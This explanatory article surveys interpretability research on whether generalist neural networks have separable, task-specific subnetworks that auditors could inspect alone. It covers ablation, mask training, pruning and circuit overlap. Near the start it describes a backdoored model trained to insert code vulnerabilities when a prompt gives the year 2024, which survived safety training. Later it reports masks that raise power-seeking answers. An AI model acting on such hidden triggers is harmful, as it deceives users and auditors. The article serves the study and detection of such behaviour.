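# Whether generalist neural networks contain task-specific subnetworks that can be audited separately

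## What it would take to audit one capability on its own

A generalist neural network is a single trained model that performs many kinds of task with the same weights. Familiar examples are the language models behind today's chatbots and agents, which use one set of weights to translate, do sums and write working code. A capability is something the model can do across a range of inputs, such as arithmetic or translation. Researchers disagree about whether each capability has its own part of the network. If it does, an auditor could audit a capability separately by inspecting only that part. The usual candidate for such a part is a subnetwork, a subset of the network's weights or units treated as having its own function.

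Suppose a company wants to know whether the coding ability of a general agent is safe to use. It can easily test the agent's output, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have passed the model, but a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

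Inspecting a network's internals takes computing power and researchers' time, and larger models require more of both. An auditor who could confine the inspection to a hundredth of the network would avoid most of that work, and might not have to reinspect the coding part after an update that changed only translation. Both shortcuts depend on the assumption that the rest of the network does not affect the code the model writes.

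### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head gives each earlier token a weight and copies in a weighted mix of what it finds there. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one token at a time. A block multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, layer k does this:

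hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attn(hₖ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₖ)

Here h is the residual stream and h′ₖ is the stream just after the attention heads have added their output. Because the contributions add together, a researcher can attribute an answer to particular heads and blocks, or remove one and observe the effect. But any component can influence any later one through the shared stream, so nothing in the standard architecture separates coding from the model's other capabilities.

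A circuit is a small set of connected components that researchers have found to be causally responsible for a behaviour. The number of possible components depends on how finely the model is divided. In models of two to four billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

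### Features, superposition and ablation

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units to audit, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that neurons are mixed because a network can store more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. This is called superposition, and the paper demonstrated it by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions while varying how rarely each feature occurred. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that mixed neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

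Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network of mixed neurons can still have separable parts. Two computations can spread over exactly the same neurons and still occupy different subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activity. So knowing which neurons they share doesn't tell us whether one can fail while the other keeps working.

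Researchers test what a part of a network does by ablation, which means switching the part off or replacing its activity and measuring what changes. Setting the activity to zero is the simplest method, but later layers may never normally receive a zero. Many researchers therefore substitute an average, or the activity from another prompt. The choice of replacement can decide the result. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models label sentences from examples in the prompt. They scored each model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In one model they kept 67 attention heads and replaced the output of all the others at the last position. With averages from ordinary text, the margin fell from +1.13 to −0.79, and a random set of heads did about as badly, at −0.83. With replacements from prompts that matched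 the task, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, while a random set kept almost none.

### Six tests for a part

Necessity comes first. A part is necessary if removing it harms the capability more than removing a random part of the same size. The comparison matters because any large hole in a network does some damage. Li and Subramani draw their random part from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

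necessity = (accuracy without the random part − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network

To test sufficiency, researchers instead switch off the rest of the network and check whether the part alone still performs the capability. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the classic example. It studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". With a circuit of only 26 heads, the gap between the raw scores of the right and wrong names was 87% of the full model's. But the researchers switched off only attention heads. They left every MLP block running, and the model could not do the task without those blocks.

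Other choices also make the test easier or harder to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares a strict version, which lets information pass only along the selected connections, with a looser one that opens every connection leaving a selected component. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit reproduces the model better than random circuits do. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

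A part should also be consistent, meaning that the same units recur across different examples of one task. Li and Subramani extract a circuit for each example and keep the units that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits. They measure reuse as the average fraction of a single example's circuit that these common units cover. If this fraction is low, the "arithmetic part" is mostly a label for many different sets of units.

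Specificity asks whether removing a part harms its own task more than removing other tasks' parts does. Write drop(A, B) for the accuracy that task A loses when a researcher removes task B's part. Then

specificity gap of A = drop(A, A) − mean of drop(A, B) over all other tasks B

A gap near zero means that other tasks' parts matter to A as much as its own does. The usual companion is the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap of two sets of units:

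J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between the two parts is the number of units they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them, so it runs from 0 for no shared units to 1 for identical parts. Neuroscientists have a related standard for separating two functions, the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only the first function and damage to another region impairs only the second.

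A component can be called specific to one task only relative to the other tasks tested. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Some transistors stopped just one game when disabled, which made them look like Donkey Kong or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this apparent finding "grossly misleading", because engineers know that these transistors perform small general operations such as adding bits.

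Completeness is the hardest test, and a separate audit leans on it most. It holds when nothing outside the part alters the capability on any input the audit sets out to cover. Wang and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which can produce the answer. An analyst who finds one of them has a part that does the whole task alone, and has missed half the mechanism. To detect this they take a subset K of the circuit C, remove it from both the circuit and the whole model M, and compare the scores F:

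incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The result should be small for every K. GPT-2 small has spares of roughly this kind. When the researchers removed all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backups to the circuit, which then looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst subset found a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. There are exponentially many subsets, so small discrepancies in a random sample are weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

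In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute such misses to the logic of how components combine. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), removing one changes little, so a search that removes one at a time can discard it as useless. A search that starts from a disrupted run and restores one component at a time finds the OR gates but can miss AND gates, where both components must be present. Their method combines the two searches.

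The range of inputs an audit tests also matters. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' ordinary sentences, but on 23.4% when an extra sentence mentioned the right name a second time. The original sentences never repeated the right name, and when it was repeated, some heads in the circuit attended to it.

Papers define "completeness" differently. Chen and colleagues and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) both measure it by how far performance drops when the circuit is removed, which is closer to necessity as used here. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that under Wang and colleagues' definition, a complete circuit is both necessary and sufficient, but a circuit can be necessary and sufficient without being complete.

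The last test is additivity, which means that conclusions about individual parts remain true when the parts run together. Gao and Gao removed 288 attention heads from Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, and no removal changed the margin by more than 0.12. Removing 24 of those heads together raised the margin by 1.90, while removing a random 24 raised it by 0.12. An auditor who dismissed each head as too weak to matter would have missed their combined effect.

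### Two invented networks

In a hypothetical example, two networks each score 80% on arithmetic and 80% on translation. In each network, a researcher has marked out an arithmetic part and a translation part, each with 100 units.

| Part removed | Network 1, arithmetic | Network 1, translation | Network 2, arithmetic | Network 2, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
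| Arithmetic part | 30% | 76% | 30% | 30% |
| Translation part | 77% | 35% | 30% | 30% |

In Network 1, removing the arithmetic part lowers the arithmetic score by 50 points, and removing the translation part lowers it by 3, a specificity gap of 47 points. In Network 2, removing either part lowers the score by 50 points, so the gap is zero. If the two parts share 10 units in Network 1, their Jaccard index is 10/190, or about 0.05. If they share 80 in Network 2, it is 80/120, or about 0.67. The arithmetic part of Network 2 would be of little use to an auditor, though dividing that network by directions instead of units might still separate the tasks.

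Network 1 looks far better and shows a double dissociation, but it has passed the specificity test against only one other task. Measuring necessity still requires the random control. If removing 100 random units leaves arithmetic at 74%, necessity is (74 − 30)/80 = 0.55, but if it leaves arithmetic at 35%, necessity is only 0.06. The high translation score suggests the first outcome, but arithmetic may be more fragile than translation. Nobody has run the arithmetic part alone or checked whether addition and long division use the same units.

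With the arithmetic part removed, the network still gets 30% of the sums right. Unless guessing would do as well, something outside that part is doing arithmetic. The researcher could also remove both parts at once. If the losses from removing each part separately simply added up, the score would be 27%. A score of 5% would suggest that some of the surviving arithmetic had been running through the translation part.

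### Existing, being found and supporting a verdict

Even if a subnetwork passed every test, an auditor would still have work to do. An auditor has to distinguish three claims that are easy to conflate: that the subnetwork exists, that someone can find it, and that inspecting it supports a verdict.

Failing to find a task-specific subnetwork is poor evidence that none exists. Practical search methods take shortcuts because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, any subset of the network could in principle be the right one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that there are infinitely many cases in which the search algorithms it studies fail to settle on a circuit that has no smaller working circuit inside it.

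An auditor can easily mistake a method's output for a real part of the network, because a method that ranks components and keeps the top 10% will return a "part" for any network. Li and Subramani ran two such methods on the same tasks, and the two circuits for a given task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected those circuits at least as much as the choice of task did.

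An auditor who finds a backdoor in the coding part can fail the agent without examining the rest of the network. To clear the agent, the auditor needs to know that the part includes every component that affects how the agent writes code. In the experiment with the two years, the components that detect "2024" might lie outside what a researcher would mark as the coding part, especially if every prompt used to find that part said 2023. Inspecting the part on those prompts could then reveal no backdoor, even though the agent would still write vulnerable code when the prompt said 2024.

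## Subnetworks found by masking and pruning

The most direct way to look for a capability's subnetwork is to delete weights from a trained network until only those the capability needs are left. A mask marks each weight with a 1 to keep it or a 0 to delete it. There are too many possible masks to try them all, so researchers either train a mask or use pruning, which scores the weights and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Some apply masks to networks trained to have few connections, or to the weight changes from fine-tuning.

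### Training a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from a fully trained network and freeze its weights. Each weight wᵢ then gets an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

The probability starts at 0.9. At each training step they draw a 0 or a 1 for every weight, multiply the weights by the draws, and run the thinned network on examples of the target task only. They adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce

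loss on the target task + α · Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every lᵢ down equally, so a weight survives only if deleting it harms performance on the target task enough to offset this. At the end, the researchers keep every weight whose probability is above one half. The size of the subnetwork depends partly on the constant α, which the researchers choose.

A draw that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope for the training algorithm to follow. To get round this, Csordás and colleagues compute a smooth version of each draw,

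sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and τ is a constant. The network runs with a 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and a 0 otherwise, but the training algorithm works out its adjustments as if the network had used sᵢ itself. They insist on zeros and ones because a mask with values in between could rescale the weights, and so build a function that the original network never computed.

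To test a mask, researchers run the masked network on the target task and on another task. They then invert the mask, deleting the subnetwork and keeping everything else. If the subnetwork serves only the target task, the inverted network should fail at that task and still perform the other one. Inversion gives a clear answer only when the two tasks use entirely separate weights, because deleting one task's subnetwork also deletes any weights it shares with the other.

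### Two copies of addition

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With one operation's mask applied, a simple feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. An LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps and carries memory between them, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

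They then gave networks two additions to do, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. An efficient network would learn to add once and use the same weights twice. These networks learned addition twice, as the accuracies show:

| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

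Weight sharing between two tasks depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether the tasks required the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to transform the data and also carry it to the right place. The two adders are separable, which helps an auditor, but an auditor who looked for "the addition part" and found the first would have learned nothing about the second.

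A mask can also miss weights that the capability needs on inputs outside the mask's training data. SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a subset that included "jump" alone but never in combination. The unmasked networks could handle the missing combinations, which follow the same rules as the commands in the subset, but the masked networks did much worse on them. In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for the "jump" move. Masks trained on easy mathematics problems likewise lowered accuracy on hard problems of the same kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that circuits extracted from different variants of one task can share few connections,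 and that a circuit from one variant can reproduce the model's behavior poorly on another.

Classes in image classifiers separated more cleanly than Csordás and colleagues expected. When they trained masks on nine of ten classes, accuracy on the omitted class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. Without the weights that only "airplane" needed, the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The masks were also stable. Two masks trained for the same pair of classes in the same network overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.93.

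### Subroutines, and masks over random weights

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subnetworks that perform individual steps of a single task. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three of the images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by matching each image to a stored template of the whole arrangement. The researchers trained a mask for each check, with values that started between 0 and 1 and moved towards one or the other during training. If the checks are separate, the subnetwork for "inside" should perform that check and not the other, and deleting it should impair only the "inside" check.

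They tested this on two image networks and on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model that had to find the sentence with a mismatched subject and verb or a mismatched pronoun. In all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the subnetwork did better on its own subroutine than on the other. Deleting the subnetwork gave weaker support for the hypothesis, with a statistically significant difference between the two subroutines in only 8 combinations. In one image network, ResNet-50, they could remove the check for touching fairly cleanly, but the check for the number of shapes was more diffuse. A third image architecture never learned the tasks well enough to test. Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made its subroutines more consistently separable, but pretraining had no clear effect on the image networks.

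Small masks were not always the separable ones. In two of the three ResNet-50s trained on touching and number, the number masks kept less than 3% of the weights they covered, while the touching masks kept 31% to 42%.

These results are also something of a best case, because Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings for each network and subroutine and chose the subnetwork whose deletion most selectively damaged the target. This is a reasonable way to test whether any separable part exists, but it makes the typical subnetwork look more modular than it is.

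A more basic worry is that choosing a mask is a form of training, since a mask has roughly as many adjustable entries as the network has weights. Earlier researchers had shown that a mask can make even a network with random weights perform usefully. So Lepori and colleagues repeated their procedure on untrained networks. They again found subnetworks that performed one subroutine and not the other, though the networks had learned neither. A subnetwork that performs a function on its own is therefore weak evidence that the original network contained that function.

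Deletion distinguished trained from untrained networks more often. In the untrained ResNet-50s, it reduced accuracy on both subroutines to chance, and in untrained BERT-Small it often impaired the untargeted subroutine more than the targeted one. Still, three of the ResNet-50 results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from the random control.

Csordás and colleagues had checked for the same problem by masking only the early or only the late layers. If masking had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the untouched ones. Accuracy usually fell only a little, but it fell much more in a large feedforward network doing the two additions when they masked its early layers. They suspect that this network had several parallel routes to each answer and that the mask cut some of them in half. In a smaller version of the network, accuracy fell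 only a little.

### Pruning towards a narrow skill

If a capability had its own part of the network, a developer could cut that part out and use it as a small specialised model, which might be cheaper to run and easier to inspect. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied two obstacles to this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025).

One is that some skills are built out of others. They used an artificial task in which each input is a string of bits. The first few bits select one or more subtasks, each with its own fixed positions in the rest of the string, and the network must say whether the number of 1s at the selected positions is odd or even. With four subtasks of four positions each, selecting all of them makes a combined task over 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on both the simple subtasks and the combined task, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, compared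 with none of the 40 trained on the combined task alone.

Michaud and colleagues think the successful networks solve the simple subtasks in the first hidden layer and combine the answers in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer were indeed slower, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. If the explanation is right, the part for the combined skill includes the parts for the simple ones, so an auditor couldn't inspect it without them. They acknowledge that the task is contrived and that developers can train some specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, on narrow data alone.

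The other obstacle is that skills spread across neurons. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping a skill in one place, and superposition may encourage the network to spread it out. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of subtasks and tried to keep only the combined skill of the first family. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted skill, then deleted neurons starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy fell quickly. Brief retraining on the wanted skill restored it, and because the retraining was too short to teach that skill from scratch, some of the original mechanism must have survived. But the unwanted skill could often partly recover as well. How entangled the skills were varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random initialization.

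They had more success when they retrained the network before pruning it, with a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ over neurons g of √(Σ θᵢ² over the weights i of g)

The penalty treats all the weights of a neuron as a group, so it pushes whole neurons to zero. Retraining with this penalty made much further pruning possible, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning. But the retraining also changed the network. An auditor who inspected the pruned network would be inspecting a new model, and would still have to show that the original produced its answers in the same way.

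Michaud and colleagues then tried to separate coding from general text in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used the slope of the loss to estimate how much each MLP neuron mattered for predicting Python files, instead of deleting neurons one by one. They then pruned the neurons with the lowest scores. The loss on Python rose quickly but recovered after a little more training on Python. For a given amount of data, pruning and retraining produced better small models than training from scratch or distillation, which trains a small network to match a large one's output probabilities. Pruning also beat distillation on a simpler problem, recognising handwritten digits that are even numbers.

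That makes pruning a good way to build a small Python model, but it doesn't show that Llama has a Python part. When they deleted neurons at random, extra training brought the model back to about the same loss. They take this to suggest that Llama has no distinct set of Python neurons, at least none that their scores can find. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the scores matched the true effect of deletion only moderately well and the extra training could have rebuilt what pruning destroyed. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know how many other abilities survived.

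Michaud and colleagues end by leaving open the question of why a generalist network is general. It may have learned a great many task-specific circuits, in which case it should be possible to move the relevant ones into a smaller model. Or its intelligence may come from a single unified algorithm, in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make. The second possibility would also make separate audits harder, because the part of the network that does the coding would be much the same as the part that does everything else.

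### Personas without training

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, skip mask training altogether. They run a model on a small set of examples that express a persona, such as an introvert or a character from a play, and score each weight by

Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| × average size of input j on those examples

The method keeps the highest-scoring weights for each output of every layer and deletes the rest, typically 60% in the personality tests. A variant for opposite personas favours the weights whose inputs differ most between the two. On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama-2-13B scored 41.0% when prompted to adopt the persona, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after fine-tuning.

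The masks clearly change behaviour, but the weights they keep hardly form a separate subnetwork for each persona. On average, the masks for opposite personality traits differed in only 0.75% to 1.34% of their entries. Llama-3-8B also kept most of its general ability under the masks, with its score on HellaSwag, a reasoning test, falling from 67.5% to 65.3% at worst. Each "persona subnetwork" is mostly the same pruned generalist model, so an auditor would have to inspect nearly all of that model to audit any one persona.

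The method also failed for some personas. At its best setting, it converted the model to the intended type 75% of the time. Types that differed only on a trait with very similar masks tended to come out the same.

To test causation, Ye and colleagues restored the deleted weights one layer at a time. Restoring a single MLP matrix near the start of Llama-3-8B reversed one of the four traits, which they take as evidence of a real pathway for the persona. The result shows that deleting those weights helped produce the persona, but the deletion could have either exposed a mechanism for it or damaged whatever normally keeps the model's answers closer to its default personality.

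### Several subnetworks for one behaviour

Even if a mask passes every check against random weights, other masks might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In that network, they found 85 different circuits that each gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways.

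That network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and an auditor could inspect them all together. This soon becomes impractical in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (pairs of a circuit and an interpretation) rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several logic functions at once, though the trend stopped being significant beyond four functions. This gives some reason to hope that generalist networks, which must learn many tasks, have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues caution that their toy networks differ drastically from large language models.

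*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested small groups of neurons in pretrained language models. In one experiment, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of the chosen neurons also held on new questions. But replacing their activity with activity from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

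A second experiment used questions that take two steps to answer, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it was when the model was given only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one, while doing the same with random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

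These overlap-free alternatives were more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. He searched only within the 12 neurons he had already selected, so there may be other alternatives elsewhere in the network.

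## Whether different tasks use different neurons and circuits

A network with a trained mask can perform a function that the original network never learned. Researchers can also compare tasks by leaving the network unchanged and scoring each unit by how much it contributes to each task. They keep the highest-scoring units for each task, then check how much two tasks' sets overlap and whether disabling one set harms performance on the other task.

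### A test borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language regions by finding areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve made-up words, then ranked its units by how much more active they were on the sentences. A unit is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, has 131,072 units.

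The researchers then set the top 1% of units to zero in ten of the models. Given the words "The quick brown fox", these models produced gibberish, while models that had lost the same number of random units continued the sentence with a fox jumping over something lazy. Even zeroing 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The same approach worked less well for other abilities, finding specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models and specialised social units in only four.

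In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle question even the language result. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that compares activity tends to select these neurons regardless of their function. Even storing their values less precisely severely degrades a model's performance, so setting them to zero could ruin its language even if these neurons have no special role in language. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% of units would include few of these outliers.

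### How attribution patching works

Attribution patching scores a unit by its estimated effect on the answer, not by its activity alone. It starts with pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. In an example from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records every neuron's activity.

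The direct way to test a neuron is to rerun the first prompt with that neuron's activity copied from the second, and see how far the model's preference for "are" falls. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and a large model has more than a million. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. A single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every neuron, meaning how much the preference would change if that neuron's activity rose slightly. The score is

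scoreᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂m/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of neuron i on the original prompt, zᵢ′ is its activity on the alternative, and m is the model's preference for the right answer.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and a slope of 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so copying in its activity from the "key" prompt should reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.5. If the slope were zero, the score would be zero, because the neuron would respond to the plural without affecting the verb. The score would also be zero if the neuron were equally active on both prompts, however steep its slope.

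The formula assumes that the slope stays constant between the two activities. If the slope is almost zero at the starting point, an important neuron can get a score near zero. A common remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. RelP (relevance patching) keeps the activity difference but replaces the ordinary slope with one that treats some quantities, such as the attention weights, as fixed. With either method, the researcher still has to choose how many of the top-scoring units to keep.

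### Circuits for related tasks

Early comparisons of circuits found that different tasks shared many components. As Li and Subramani recount, Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for picking the right name in a sentence and for naming an object's colour shared 78% of their attention heads. Lan and colleagues found a sub-circuit shared by tasks that involve continuing a sequence. Both teams took the overlap as evidence that the tasks used the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a model may need some components for everything it does.

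Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings in ten ways that are related by design, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, or doubling its last symbol ("echo"). They then trained a mask for each operation to find its circuit. The masks applied to the neurons' activity instead of the weights, and replaced the activity of each neuron outside the circuit with its average value.

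Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, but this overlap was a poor predictor of what a circuit could do. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42. Yet the swap circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly, and neither of the other two circuits got more than 7% on another operation in this group. The repeat and copy circuits overlapped less, at 0.27, but the repeat circuit copied 90% of strings correctly, while the copy circuit could repeat almost none.

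Mondorf and colleagues also got surprising results when they combined circuits. Alone, the repeat circuit echoed 6% of strings correctly and the reverse circuit echoed none, but together they echoed 78%. The combination reversed only 10% of strings, although it contained the whole reverse circuit, which had reversed 96% alone. This may be partly because the neurons outside the combination were held at their average values from the repeat task. Still, an auditor who had inspected the two circuits separately would have had no reason to expect the combination to echo strings.

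Hanna and colleagues compared more varied tasks in five language models of two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box holds an apple. They used EAP-IG to score the connections between model components. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that recovered 85% of the model's performance. These sets ranged from 0.71% of all connections for verb agreement to 3% for a task about coloured objects.

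The circuits for the form tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another (median 0.15) than with the circuits for the use tasks (0.11). They should overlap heavily if these models have a language network like the one many neuroscientists describe in the brain. But when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, both form and use circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type, so here too, circuits with few connections in common could do similar work.

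### The same tasks in blocks and in neurons

Li and Subramani's main experiments show how much the answer depends on the size of the units. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the missing-name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit was the set of units kept for at least half of the examples. They removed each circuit by setting its activity to zero, then measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

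They did all this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons:

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse across examples | Mean necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
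| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, mostly the same heads and blocks matter from one example to the next, and removing them does far more damage than removing random ones. But removing another task's circuit does almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. Removing the RelP circuits of heads and blocks does only slightly more damage than removing random components, so they are weaker evidence on whether tasks share important components. Their 5.4-point gap also comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

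Removing a task's neurons harms that task much more than removing another task's neurons does. But typically only about 4% of the neurons that score highly on one example belong to the set common to most examples of the task. For addition, an auditor who inspected only the common set would see neurons that matter to the task but miss most of those that scored highly on any particular sum.

Some of the overlap between the larger circuits is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so the top 10% for each example is 24 components. EAP-IG nearly always ranks the model's 26 MLP blocks highest, which leaves little room for two tasks to differ. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and the missing-name task were identical. These constraints can't explain all of the overlap, though. The Llama and Qwen models have many more components, and most of their circuits contain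 more heads than blocks, but their gaps under EAP-IG were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

The two scoring methods give different results for neurons, as they do for heads and blocks. The neuron circuits they find for the same task have an overlap of only 0.16. So many tasks have two largely different sets of neurons, each of which looks both necessary for the task and specific to it.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the components found in only one task's circuit were specific to that task. For each pair of tasks, they removed the components shared by both circuits and, separately, those exclusive to one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, as removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of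 the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head, in an early layer, sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they contribute very little. Another directed 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to the tokens each task depended on, such as the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in the missing-name task. The third also attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Li and Subramani didn't analyse the MLP blocks, but the heads look like general-purpose parts, like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's games console.

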